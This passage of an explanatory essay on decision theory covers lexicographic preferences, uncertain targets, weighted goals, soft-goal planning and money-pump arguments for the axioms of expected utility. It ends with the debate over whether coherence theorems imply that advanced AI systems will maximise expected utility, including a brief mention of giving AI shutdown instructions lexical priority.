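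The proof works only if the first value has too many levels to list. If outcomes are certain and a parcel can only be safe or lost, we can give a safe delivery a utility of 2 + t and a lost one a utility of t. If outcomes are uncertain, the probability of losing the parcel can be any number from 0 to 1, so the proof applies again. A courier who cares first about not losing the parcel and only then about being on time therefore has no utility function over plans, even if we don't require it to be an average.

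A list of numbers can represent her preferences. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) explains this method, called lexicographic expected utility. Each outcome has a list of utilities, and we average each position separately. We then compare plans as a dictionary orders words, moving to the second number only if the first numbers are equal. For this courier, delivery on time is (1, 1), late delivery is (1, 0) and a lost parcel is (0, 0). Plan A averages (1, 0.90) and Plan B averages (0.95, 0.95), so she chooses Plan A.

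These preferences meet every axiom except continuity. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two lists have a definite order. Independence holds because mixing two plans with the same third plan shrinks all the differences between them by the same factor, so the same position still determines their ranking, and the ranking does not change.

Lists also work better than giving the higher value infinite weight. Smith describes a doctor who must choose between three medicines that would all cure a patient but have different chances of killing him: 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, so all three medicines are equally bad. With lists, the doctor must choose the third.

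### The problem of small risks

Lists do not remove the main objection to lexical priority, which is that the lower value almost never matters when outcomes are uncertain. Driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend carries a tiny risk of killing someone. If life has priority over headaches, the friend must put up with the headache. Similarly, two real routes almost never carry exactly the same chance of losing a parcel, so the courier would hardly ever have a tie to break and would act as if punctuality did not matter.

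In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that lexical priority has no satisfactory way to handle risk. If any chance of violating the higher value rules out an action, almost everything is forbidden. If only certainty rules it out, the priority has no effect, because almost nothing is certain. A threshold in between leads to a paradox. Suppose the courier ignores risks of loss below one in 1,000, and a shortcut carries a risk of one in 1,100. She may take it on each of ten deliveries, considered separately. But the ten together carry a risk of about nine in 1,000, so she may not take it on all ten.

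She could apply the threshold to the whole series instead. Huemer objects, using the example of a rule against ever knowingly punishing an innocent person. Suppose courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, the total risk would still far exceed the threshold, so the rule would forbid having criminal courts. If each juror counted only the risks from their own past trials, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

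Smith defends a threshold, developing an idea of the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. Before averaging, we leave out any outcome whose probability is below the threshold. This allows the drive to the pharmacy, but it can make the answer depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose my friend takes one pill from a pile of 10 million identical pills, ten of which are poisoned, and the threshold is one in 5 million. If "my friend takes a poisoned pill" is one outcome, its probability is one in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and we may ignore them all.

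Smith's solution is to decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Dividing an outcome into ten equally abnormal ones does not make any of them more abnormal, so how finely we divide outcomes no longer affects which risks we ignore. But we may then have to treat two equally probable deaths differently, which is hard to accept if what matters is the chance that someone dies.

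Some priorities need neither lists nor thresholds. The philosopher James Griffin described cases in which enough of one good outranks any amount of another, and both goods can still be measured on one scale. Suppose the badness of n headaches is n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1, and the badness of a death is 1,000. No number of headaches is then as bad as a death. Yet the badness of one headache is about 0.001, so preventing it is worth a risk of death of nearly one in a million. This scale gives sensible answers about both the death and the drive. Its drawback is that if a million people already have headaches, one more adds only about a millionth as much badness as the first did.

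Benavoli and colleagues propose that an AI system give lexical priority to an instruction to shut down, because on a single scale enough completed tasks could outweigh any fixed bonus for obeying. They acknowledge that putting a rule such as "do not kill" first might stop a robot from driving at all. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences.

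### Is it irrational to violate continuity?

The problem of small risks makes lexicographic preferences look impractical for most purposes, but it does not show that they are incoherent. To show that, a defender of utility functions needs an argument for continuity. Gustafsson tries to defend all four axioms with money-pump arguments. He thinks he succeeds for completeness, transitivity and independence, but concedes that his argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument".

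His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death for the chance of a second bar. Since she prefers two bars to one, she should also prefer one and a half bars to one. And she prefers one bar for certain to two bars with any risk of death. So if she has two bars and a risk of death, she will give up half a bar to remove the risk. She will give up the same half bar whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, even though the reduction in risk can be arbitrarily small.

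In an ordinary money pump, the agent ends up with what she could have kept for free, less the payment. Here her half bar buys something she cares about, the removal of a risk. Gustafsson therefore needs a stronger principle, which forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in one's prospects. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, but still finds it compelling.

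The argument also works in reverse against an agent who would pay a fixed amount for any chance, however small, of something she values above everything else. She might reply that the prize is infinitely better than what she has. Gustafsson answers that she should then be willing to pay any finite amount for the tiniest increase in her chance, which he calls fanatical. Most people would agree that it is, but someone who sincerely puts one value before all others has already accepted that consequence.

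## Do uncertain targets and weighted goals amount to a utility function?

Neither of the courier's fixed goals, "delivered by noon" and "delivered by one o'clock", gives a late parcel the right value. A defender of goals can suggest a better goal, delivering the parcel while the recipient can still use it. This goal is also binary, but the courier may not know when the recipient will stop needing the parcel, so a late delivery has some chance of meeting it. The defender can also suggest keeping several fixed goals and assigning a number to each, so that the agent can add up the numbers for the goals an outcome meets.

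### Targets that are themselves uncertain

Let T be the agent's target, meaning the lowest-ranked outcome that would still be good enough. An outcome x meets the target if x ≽ T. The agent may be uncertain about T as well as about X, the result of her plan. Suppose the two are independent, so that learning the result would tell her nothing about the target. For each outcome x, the chance that the plan leads to x and that x is good enough is then the product of the two separate chances. Adding these up over all outcomes gives

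P(X meets T) = Σ P(x meets T) × P(X = x).

If we write U(x) for P(x meets T), the right-hand side is the formula for expected utility. An agent who maximises her chance of meeting an independent, uncertain target therefore maximises expected utility. *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) derived this result for lotteries with known probabilities. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extended it to Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own.

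Suppose the recipient can certainly use a parcel that arrives on time, can never use a lost one, and can use a late one with probability v. Plan A then meets the courier's goal with probability 0.90 + 0.10v, and Plan B meets it with probability 0.95. These are the same expressions as before, but v is now the probability that the recipient can use a late parcel, and the courier can learn more about whether they can by phoning them.

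We can also construct a target from a utility function. If there are finitely many outcomes, we rescale the function to run from 0 to 1. We then set the probability that T is a particular outcome to that outcome's utility minus the utility of the outcome ranked just below it. If v is 0.8, the target is "an hour late" with probability 0.8 and "on time" with probability 0.2. The chance that an outcome meets T is the sum of these differences up to that outcome, which equals its utility. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that if an agent obeys Savage's axioms, we cannot tell from her preferences whether she is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting a target.

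Uncertain targets can explain some cautious choices. Suppose the person in the earlier example, who keeps her savings of $1,000 rather than stake them on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000, is expecting a repair bill. The bill will be at most $10,000, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it will be at most $1,000. If all she wants is to pay it, she has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding if she keeps her savings and a 20 per cent chance if she gambles. Keeping them therefore makes sense even if she doesn't dislike risk or get less pleasure from each extra dollar.

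Castagnoli and Li Calzi use the same idea to explain why utility seems to be both ordinal and cardinal. Whether an outcome meets a given target depends only on how the two rank, but its chance of meeting an uncertain target is a probability, and differences between probabilities are meaningful. With v at 0.8, the step from lost to late is four times the step from late to on time, because the target is four times as likely to be "an hour late" as "on time".

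### Where the grades come from

Both papers assume that the agent can already rank all the outcomes. Without a ranking, it may be indeterminate whether an outcome meets a target. If the target were a career as good as music, the would-be lawyer could not say whether law would meet it. She could instead list which careers would satisfy her needs for each way those needs might turn out. But each career would then have a probability of satisfying her needs, and these probabilities would rank all the careers, which an agent with incomplete preferences cannot accept.

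The method also needs a different probability for each level of the utility function. This is consistent with Haddawy and Hanks's theorem that ranking plans by their chance of success matches expected utility only if utility has two values. If we describe the courier's outcomes more fully, "late but still useful" is a success and "late and useless" is a failure, so utility has only two values. "An hour late" gets a value in between because that description leaves out the recipient's situation.

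This explanation works only if usefulness is all that matters. Suppose the parcel is a passport for an evening flight. The traveller can certainly use it at one o'clock but would rather not spend an hour waiting for it. The courier may still set v at 0.8 after comparing the delay with a gamble, but no event with probability 0.2 would make the late passport useless. We can construct a target, but only from an imaginary random draw unrelated to the traveller or the flight. It would be strange to call the result of that draw the courier's goal.

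Castagnoli and Li Calzi knew that the target needs an interpretation and suggested three. It could be what the agent would get by staying out of the choice, a threshold for ruin that she does not know exactly, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. They admitted that none seemed completely convincing, though they found them more illuminating than the usual accounts of cardinal utility. The threshold for ruin seems the best of the three because it is a real requirement that a person can be uncertain about.

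### When the target depends on the result

The equivalence can fail if the target and the result are correlated. Suppose the parcel is a birthday cake, and a late cake has a 0.4 chance of being useful overall. Plan A runs late only in heavy traffic, which also delays the guests, so when Plan A is late, the chance that the cake is still useful rises to 0.9. Plan A then succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is higher than Plan B's 0.95.

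A third plan is also on time with probability 0.90 and an hour late with probability 0.10, but its delays come from breakdowns unrelated to traffic. It succeeds with probability 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.94, which is lower than Plan B's. A courier who maximises the chance of success prefers Plan A to Plan B and Plan B to the third plan. No utility function over "on time", "late" and "lost" can represent these preferences, because Plan A and the third plan give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

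In this respect targets are more general than expected utility, as *Relations Between Stochastic Orderings and generalized Stochastic Precedence* (2013) also notes. A defender of utility functions can restore the equivalence by treating "late in heavy traffic" and "late for another reason" as different outcomes, or by letting utility depend on the state of the world. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, an investor needs a higher return when inflation is high than when it is low. They think it is easier to set a separate target for each inflation rate than to compare utilities across rates. That is plausible, but they support it with examples, not experiments.

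A target can depend on the offer without changing the result. Simon expected people to raise their aspiration level when good options are easy to find. Suppose a seller who hopes for $20,000 judges each offer against a target halfway between $20,000 and that offer. An offer of $25,000 raises the target to $22,500, which the offer still meets. An offer of $16,000 lowers it to $18,000, which the offer still misses. An offer meets the adjusted target exactly when it meets the original one, so we can do the calculation with the original target.

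### Separate targets for separate attributes

Outcomes that differ in several attributes seem to require several targets. Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, developed a method for setting a target for each attribute. They assumed that an agent's utility depends only on which targets an outcome meets. In the simplest case, the agent is satisfied only if the outcome meets all the targets, and the utility of an outcome is the probability that it meets them all.

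This simple version cannot represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose a household gives a utility of 0 to having no car, 0.8 to having either one of two cars, and 1 to having both. The cars are substitutes, since the second adds only 0.2 once the household has the first. If these utilities were probabilities of meeting two targets, then:

1. A household with only the first car would succeed whenever it did not need the second, so the second would be unnecessary with probability 0.8.
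2. By the same reasoning, the first car would be unnecessary with probability 0.8.
3. Two events with probability 0.8 must occur together with probability at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
4. The household would therefore need neither car with probability at least 0.6, and having no car would have a utility of at least 0.6, not 0.

Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, showed that utility functions for several attributes cannot always take this form. They also examined a more flexible form, which gives a separate utility to each set of targets that an outcome might meet. For two attributes, Fantozzi, in *The Target-Based Utility Model*, writes their formula as

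U(x₁, x₂) = u₁F₁(x₁) + u₂F₂(x₂) + (1 − u₁ − u₂)F₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Here F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities of meeting each target, F₁₂ is the probability of meeting both, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of meeting only the first or only the second. If the household's targets are simply to have one car and to have the other, we can set both u₁ and u₂ to 0.8. The last coefficient is then −0.6, and having both cars is worth 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. The formula fits, but probabilities alone are no longer enough, because the household must also assign a utility to meeting only one of the two targets.

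Tsetlin and Winkler found that even this form does not cover every utility function, though it covers some well-known classes. Improving two attributes together may be worth more or less than the sum of the separate improvements. In the formula, this difference comes from the last term and equals (1 − u₁ − u₂) times the probability that both attributes miss their targets before the improvements and meet them after. Since a probability is never negative, the form excludes any utility function for which the difference is positive at some levels of the attributes and negative at others.

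A delivery firm's preferences might not fit this pattern. Its first van is useless without a driver, so vans and drivers' hours start out as complements. Once the firm can deliver nearly all its parcels, either another van or more overtime would deliver the few that remain, so the two become substitutes.

The original equivalence still holds if we rank whole outcomes and use one target for all of them. For example, the household could need at least one car with probability 0.8 and both with probability 0.2. Having no car would then never be enough, one car would be enough with probability 0.8, and two would always be enough. Bordley and LiCalzi similarly describe a buyer who would accept a house if its price is reasonable or if its location and facilities are both good enough. This approach is less simple than setting a separate target for each attribute.

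Bordley and Kirkwood also considered penalties that grow as an outcome falls further short of its target. In *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis*, Yan, Huynh and colleagues (2013) object that this conflicts with Bordley and Kirkwood's own definition, under which utility depends only on whether an outcome meets the target. The objection is correct, because an agent who prefers a small shortfall to a large one even when she knows the target exactly is using more than a binary goal.

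### Goals with weights

Weighted goals define a utility function without involving uncertainty. In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) write each goal as a logical formula, such as "high pay and short hours", and give it a numerical weight. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the goals it meets. If the job seeker gives high pay a weight of 3 and short hours a weight of 2, she prefers a well-paid job with long hours to a badly paid one with short hours. Her unweighted goals had left these two jobs unranked.

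If only single facts have weights, each fact adds the same amount whatever else is true, so the household would have to value two cars at 1.6. Adding a third goal, "has both cars", with a weight of −0.6 corrects the total to 1. The same method works for any finite number of yes-or-no facts. We give the empty combination a weight equal to the utility of the outcome in which none of the facts is true. We give every other combination a weight equal to the utility of the outcome in which only its facts are true, minus the weights of all the smaller combinations it contains, including the empty one. Every utility function over these facts can be written this way, with exactly one set of weights.

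The price is the number of weights. Ten facts can require 1,024, one for every possible outcome. If only pairs of facts interact, 56 are enough. Other restrictions on the formulas or the weights rule out some utility functions altogether, as the results of Uckelman and colleagues show:

| Goals allowed | Weights allowed | Utility functions they can express |
|---|---|---|
| Facts joined by "and" | Any | All |
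| Single facts and their negations | Any | Only those in which each fact adds a fixed amount |
| Any formula | Positive | All that are never negative |
| Any formula without "not" | Positive | All that are never negative and never fall when another fact becomes true |
| Facts joined by "and", without "not" | Positive | Some of those in which facts can be complements but not substitutes |
| Facts joined by "or", without "not" | Positive | Some of those in which facts can be substitutes but not complements |

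The household can avoid a negative weight by using "or". It can give 0.6 to having at least one car and 0.2 to having each car, which makes one car worth 0.8 and both worth 1. *Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, 2012) gives a pair of shoes as an example of the opposite case, complements, since one shoe alone is worth nothing. The goal "left shoe and right shoe" expresses this directly.

No set of positively weighted "or" goals can do the same, even if we allow "not". The four possible situations are having neither shoe, only the left, only the right, or both. Any "or" formula about the shoes is true in at least two of these, so it is true in at least one situation where the utility should be 0. A positive weight would make the utility in that situation positive.

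With positive weights and no restriction on formulas, we can write one goal for each complete description of an outcome and use the outcome's utility as its weight. This proves that weighted goals are very expressive, but the resulting list is just the utility function written out one outcome at a time. Weighted goals are more useful when they shorten the list. In an example from Uckelman and Endriss's *Preference Representation with Weighted Goals*, an auction bidder would pay €1 for any nonempty set of items. With ten items, the single goal "has at least one item" is enough, but we would need 1,023 weighted goals if we could only combine items using "and".

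A short list of weighted goals can still be hard to use. If each goal is a single fact, a program can find the best outcome by considering each fact separately. With more complex formulas, finding the best outcome can be NP-complete, which means that solutions are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Uckelman and Endriss point out that no version of weighted goals is at once fully expressive, as concise as possible and easy to compute with.

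### Turning optional goals into costs

Planning researchers often give a program soft goals, which are optional goals with values attached. The program looks for the plan with the highest net benefit, which is the total value of the goals the plan achieves minus the cost of its actions. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) proves that we can replace every soft goal with a compulsory one.

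For each soft goal, they add a new compulsory goal that the program must deal with after the rest of the plan. If the plan has achieved the soft goal, the program can "collect" it at no cost. If not, it must "forgo" it, at a cost equal to the soft goal's value. The total cost of a plan is then

cost of its actions + value of the soft goals it misses = value of all the soft goals − net benefit.

Since the value of all the soft goals is the same for every plan, the cheapest plan has the highest net benefit. Suppose a courier can deliver a cake worth 10 and a letter worth 4:

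| Plan | Cost of actions | Net benefit | Cost of forgone goals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver both | 9 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Deliver only the cake | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Deliver only the letter | 3 | 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Deliver neither | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Delivering only the cake is best on both measures. Every plan in the new version meets all the compulsory goals, so plans can no longer be compared by which goals they meet. The values 10 and 4 are now costs, and without them the program would have no basis for choosing which delivery to give up.

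The conversion was also useful in practice when Keyder and Geffner tested it on 180 problems from a 2008 planning competition. An ordinary planner that minimised costs solved 78 of the converted problems, while the winner of the track for planners that handled soft goals directly had solved 71 of the originals. In another test, of planners that do not guarantee the best plan, an ordinary planner working on converted problems found the best or equal best plan in nearly nine out of ten of the 110 problems. Unlike the proof, these results depend on the programs available at the time.

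Researchers sometimes have reason to keep the values explicit. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) is about shortening an existing plan to fit a cost limit while keeping as much utility as possible. It adapts an earlier method that used only compulsory goals, but represents utilities explicitly because this is a "simple way" to include them and the cost limit in the search.

### Expressive power or convenience?

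Defenders of goals can rightly claim that an agent who ranks a finite number of outcomes by expected utility never has to think in terms of utility, because she can describe the same preferences with binary goals and probabilities. If the results of her actions are certain, she can use weights or costs instead. Defenders of utility functions can rightly answer that these numbers supply exactly the information that a goal without numbers leaves out. Once the agent may attach numbers to her goals, the choice between the two languages is mostly "a question of convenience", as Bordley and LiCalzi put it.

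Convenience can still matter, because the language of targets can express a distinction that utility functions alone do not show. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine three executives who put the lowest acceptable profit at between 8 and 12 per cent, between 9 and 11 per cent, and between 10 and 14 per cent. If each considers every figure in the range equally likely, a profit of 10 per cent meets the target with probability 0.5 according to the first two and 0 according to the third. If they are all estimating the same target for the firm, they can discuss their evidence or average their answers, which gives a probability of one third. But if each has a personal target, they disagree about what they want, and pooling their evidence will not settle it. Their utility functions could be identical in the two cases.

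Expressive power is still at issue for agents whose preferences violate the axioms. The courier, for example, cares first about not losing the parcel and only then about being on time. No utility function represents her preferences, so no independent target does either. Someone who thinks her preferences are rational will therefore reject uncertain targets for the same reason they reject expected utility.

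## Can an agent without complete, consistent preferences be exploited?

Defenders of utility functions have to explain what is wrong with preferences that violate the axioms. Their best-known answer is the money pump, a series of choices in which an agent, following her own preferences, pays for something she could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson uses money pumps against both circular and incomplete preferences, though his case against circular ones needs fewer assumptions.

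### The dean and the three contracts

In Gustafsson's story, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year. Two other contracts are on the desk, one for an associate professorship at $5,500 and one for an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because an extra $500 does not make up for the lower rank. But she prefers assistant to full, because it pays $1,000 more.

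She pays the dean $20 to exchange the full professorship for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

The agent can't avoid exploitation by refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson argues that if she strictly prefers one contract to another, she must be willing to pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the one she prefers.

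She can escape by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dean will make exactly these three offers and, for simplicity, that only the last one costs money. She can then use backward induction, which means predicting her later choices and taking them into account in her earlier ones:

1. At the third offer, she would pay to exchange the associate professorship for the full one.
2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus the payment. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she would refuse.
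3. Accepting the first offer therefore means keeping the assistant professorship. She prefers it to the full one, so she accepts.

She ends up with a contract she prefers to her original one and pays nothing. The simple pump works only against people who fail to predict their later choices, either because they treat each offer as the last or because they pick a plan without asking whether they will stick to it.

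### Asking for the money first

The dean can still exploit a candidate who looks ahead if he changes the order of the offers. Gustafsson calls this the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate holds the full professorship, and the dean first offers to go away if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he offers her the associate professorship, and if she refuses that, the assistant one. The offers end as soon as she accepts one.

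| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professorship, minus $20 | She will end up as associate professor | Accept |
| 2 | Associate professorship | She will end up as assistant professor | Accept |
| 3 | Assistant professorship | She keeps the full professorship | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. She would accept the third offer, so she would accept the second to avoid ending up as an assistant professor. She therefore accepts the first, paying $20 to avoid ending up as an associate professor. She could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers. If small changes in her wealth don't change her preferences, the dean can add more rounds of offers before these and charge her more than $1,000,000.

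Backward induction is controversial when it requires an agent to trust her own good sense even after she has made a mistake. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson first supposes that the candidate could reach the third offer without making a mistake. She would accept it, so refusing the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. Gustafsson then supposes that she could reach the second offer without making a mistake. She would accept it, since refusing would be a mistake, but then refusing the first offer would have been a mistake, which is again a contradiction. She must therefore accept the first offer.

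The argument depends on six assumptions:

- The agent uses backward induction, at least at points she can reach without a mistake.
- Only options that are still open matter. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent could have had earlier. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- An agent who strictly prefers one thing to another would pay something for it.
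- The series of offers is possible. Gustafsson calls this a substantial assumption, because some outcomes may be unable to occur in the order the pump requires.
- If preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Because of the last assumption, it does not matter that few people will ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson uses the possible loss as evidence that circular preferences are already faulty, not to show that they usually do harm.

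Gustafsson agrees with the objection that the candidate's payment is sensible, since she knows she would not refuse all three offers. But he points out that her circular preferences are the only reason she can't rely on herself to refuse them all.

She could also argue that a full professorship she has paid for needlessly is a different outcome from an ordinary one, and worse for her than an associate professorship. Gustafsson replies with Broome's test, which counts two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the job for free. This is one of the more doubtful steps, because many people reasonably dislike being cheated.

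### From circles to transitivity

The Upfront Money Pump works only against agents whose strict preferences form a circle. But the transitivity axiom also rules out preferences like those of the coffee drinker, who is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first to the thousandth.

We can turn her preferences into a circle if any payment, however small, breaks her indifference between two cups. Suppose each cup comes with a hundredth of a cent for every grain of sugar in it. She now prefers each cup to the one before, because it tastes the same and comes with more money. If she would still rather have the first cup than the thousandth, which comes with just under ten cents, her strict preferences form a circle.

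This method depends on completeness. If the agent has a gap in her preferences between two options, rather than being indifferent, a small payment may not make her prefer one of them. In arguing for full transitivity, Gustafsson likewise assumes that any small loss breaks an indifference, and he relies on his earlier argument against gaps. Without completeness, his money pumps rule out circles of strict preference but not every violation of transitivity.

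### Trading between options one cannot rank

The would-be lawyer from the small-improvement argument can't rank a legal career against a musical one, even after a small change in pay. Suppose she trades a job at a law firm for one in an orchestra, then trades the orchestra job for her old law job at $100 a year less. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they leave her with a worse job than the one she started with.

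She is not in the candidate's position, because nothing in her preferences requires her to make either exchange. If she makes the first and then stays in the orchestra, she has lost nothing by her own standards. An exploiter couldn't count on her money. Gustafsson nevertheless argues that the first exchange is a mistake:

1. Making both exchanges is irrational, because she pays for what she could have kept for free.
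2. If her beliefs and preferences are rational, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational. Her original place is gone by then, and she does not prefer the orchestra to the lower-paid legal job.
4. The first choice must therefore be irrational if she goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. The first choice is therefore irrational even if she then stays in the orchestra.

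She should therefore not give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and cannot give her anything she prefers to it. This cautious rule protects her from the two exchanges, but Gustafsson uses it to construct a money pump that forces her to pay. Suppose she holds the original legal job and receives up to four offers for it. The offers end once she accepts one.

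| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she may end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $100 less | Law at $200 less, or music | Accept |
| 2 | Law, $200 less | Music | Either |
| 3 | Music | The original legal job, or music at $100 less | Accept |
| 4 | Music, $100 less | The original legal job | Either |

At the third offer, refusing could not lead to anything she prefers to the musical career and might leave her with a worse-paid version of it, so the cautious choice is to accept. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, where refusing could not lead to anything she prefers to law at $100 less and might leave her with law at $200 less. She therefore gives up $100 a year for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer. Gustafsson concludes that her preferences are at fault and that rational preferences must be complete.

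The fifth step is the weak point. Suppose she is certain that once she has joined the orchestra, she will stay. She makes the first exchange, turns down the lower-paid legal job as she expected, and is no worse off. By Gustafsson's argument, her exchange is still irrational. He admits that this may seem puzzling, but replies that he assumes nothing about how certain she is. But if she can rationally rely on her later choice, she doesn't need the rule of caution, and she is no longer forced to pay in the four-offer pump.

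### Are there coherence theorems?

Many writers on AI safety have cited theorems, often called coherence theorems, to argue that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), for example, Stephen Omohundro wrote that an expected-utility function can represent any system's preferences unless the system has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources without benefit.

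Elliott Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports this claim. Such a theorem would have to show that every agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility may follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with inconsistent degrees of belief can accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

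Thornley published the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had also criticised the use of coherence arguments, objected that every theorem has conditions. He gave a small theorem of his own about an agent that sets a price on every possible change of situation. If no series of changes that returns the agent to its starting situation makes it pay a positive total, its preferences cannot form a cycle of three options. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it ruled out only cycles.

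By the end of their exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed that an agent must be representable as maximising expected utility if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. Part of their disagreement was about a label, since Shah thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was odd. But Thornley was right on the substantive point that a theorem that assumes completeness can't show that agents need complete preferences to avoid losses.

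### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley also proposed a rule that an agent with incomplete preferences should never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, if the would-be lawyer gives up her original legal job for the orchestra, she should later refuse the same job at $100 less.

The rule also protects her from Gustafsson's four offers. If she reaches the fourth offer, she has already refused music at full pay, so she will not accept music at $100 less. If she reaches the second, she has already refused law at $100 less, so she will not accept law at $200 less. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to her original job or to music at full pay. Neither is worse for her than the job at $100 less, and the original job is better, so she has no reason to pay.

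John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something one strictly prefers. Thornley points out that this rule can make an agent miss a free gain. If she could exchange law for music and then music for better-paid law, she would refuse the first exchange and never get the raise.

Thornley's rule never requires an agent to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose she once turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because it is worse than X. If she preferred Y to Z, the rule would make her take the option she likes less. But by transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too, so an agent who looked ahead would have taken X rather than face a choice between two worse options.

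In the comments, Gustafsson objected that the rule gives up the assumption that only options still available matter. When the would-be lawyer considers the lower-paid legal job, her original job is no longer available, and he saw no reason for it to affect her choice. He also thought it circular to recommend the rule because it prevents losses, since completing her preferences would prevent them too. His book had already criticised the rule as a form of resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan.

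Thornley replied that these were objections to a different claim. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires complete preferences, whereas Thornley was asking whether advanced AI systems will have them. Thornley's argument relies only on the possibility that a system follows the rule, whether or not it has a reason to. A system that follows the rule doesn't need to complete its preferences to avoid losses.

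This is a good reply about AI systems, but it leaves the question about rationality open. Gustafsson has a point there, because it is odd to refuse an available option on account of one that no longer exists. But an agent facing unranked options has to pick one somehow. She could toss a coin without changing her preferences. It is hard to see why letting her past choices decide should be any worse, when it never makes her give up an option she prefers.

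### Does the rule complete the preferences?

The commenter Shiney asked whether the rule simply makes the agent's preferences complete. Once the would-be lawyer has given up her original job for music, she will always refuse the lower-paid legal job, as if she preferred music to it.

Thornley agreed in part. He suggested that the agent behaves as though her preferences were complete only once, for every pair of options she can't rank, she has turned down something better than one of the two. That may take a very long time or never happen. Turning down one legal job affects her choices about worse legal jobs, but not her choices about better ones or about moving to another country.

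Another commenter, Nick Anyos, asked whether an observer could ever tell that such an agent had incomplete preferences. Thornley described a test. Suppose we know that the agent prefers an option plus a dollar to the option alone. Given a choice between A and B, it picks A. We then offer to swap A for B, and it accepts, which suggests that it prefers neither. Next we offer A plus a dollar for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if this one refuses, it has a gap in its preferences.

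The charge is harder to answer when the offers depend on chance. Suppose the would-be lawyer will choose between law and music after a coin toss. Music comes with an extra $100 a year if the coin lands heads, and law does if it lands tails. She can't rank the options in either case and has not turned anything down, so she could choose law after heads and music after tails. But that plan gives her even chances of law and music, while taking the extra $100 each time would give her the same chances and more money.

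Thornley's rule covers this case only if a whole plan counts as an option that she can turn down. She then has to decide before the toss what she would do after each outcome. She can do this by picking one of the utility functions in her set and planning with it throughout. This completes her preferences for that problem, as the critics suspected, but not in general, since she can pick a different function for the next problem.

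She might also lose money because she failed to foresee an offer. That would not count against incomplete preferences in particular, because agents with complete preferences can lose money the same way. Gustafsson himself requires that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't, since losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

### Will capable agents lose their gaps?

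Whether incomplete preferences are rational does not determine whether capable agents will keep them. That depends on how strong the pressure towards coherence is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes an incentive towards coherence that may often be too weak to matter. The incentive also applies only to agents with preferences that their own choices could frustrate.

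Michael St. Jules, another commenter on Thornley's post, asked who would run a money pump on a superintelligent system. Most pumps need a carefully arranged series of offers, which is unlikely to arise without an adversary. Inconsistent traders might be exploited in financial markets, but a system could become careful about trading without completing its preferences about everything else. He added that an agent must give up some of its existing preferences to remove a weakness.

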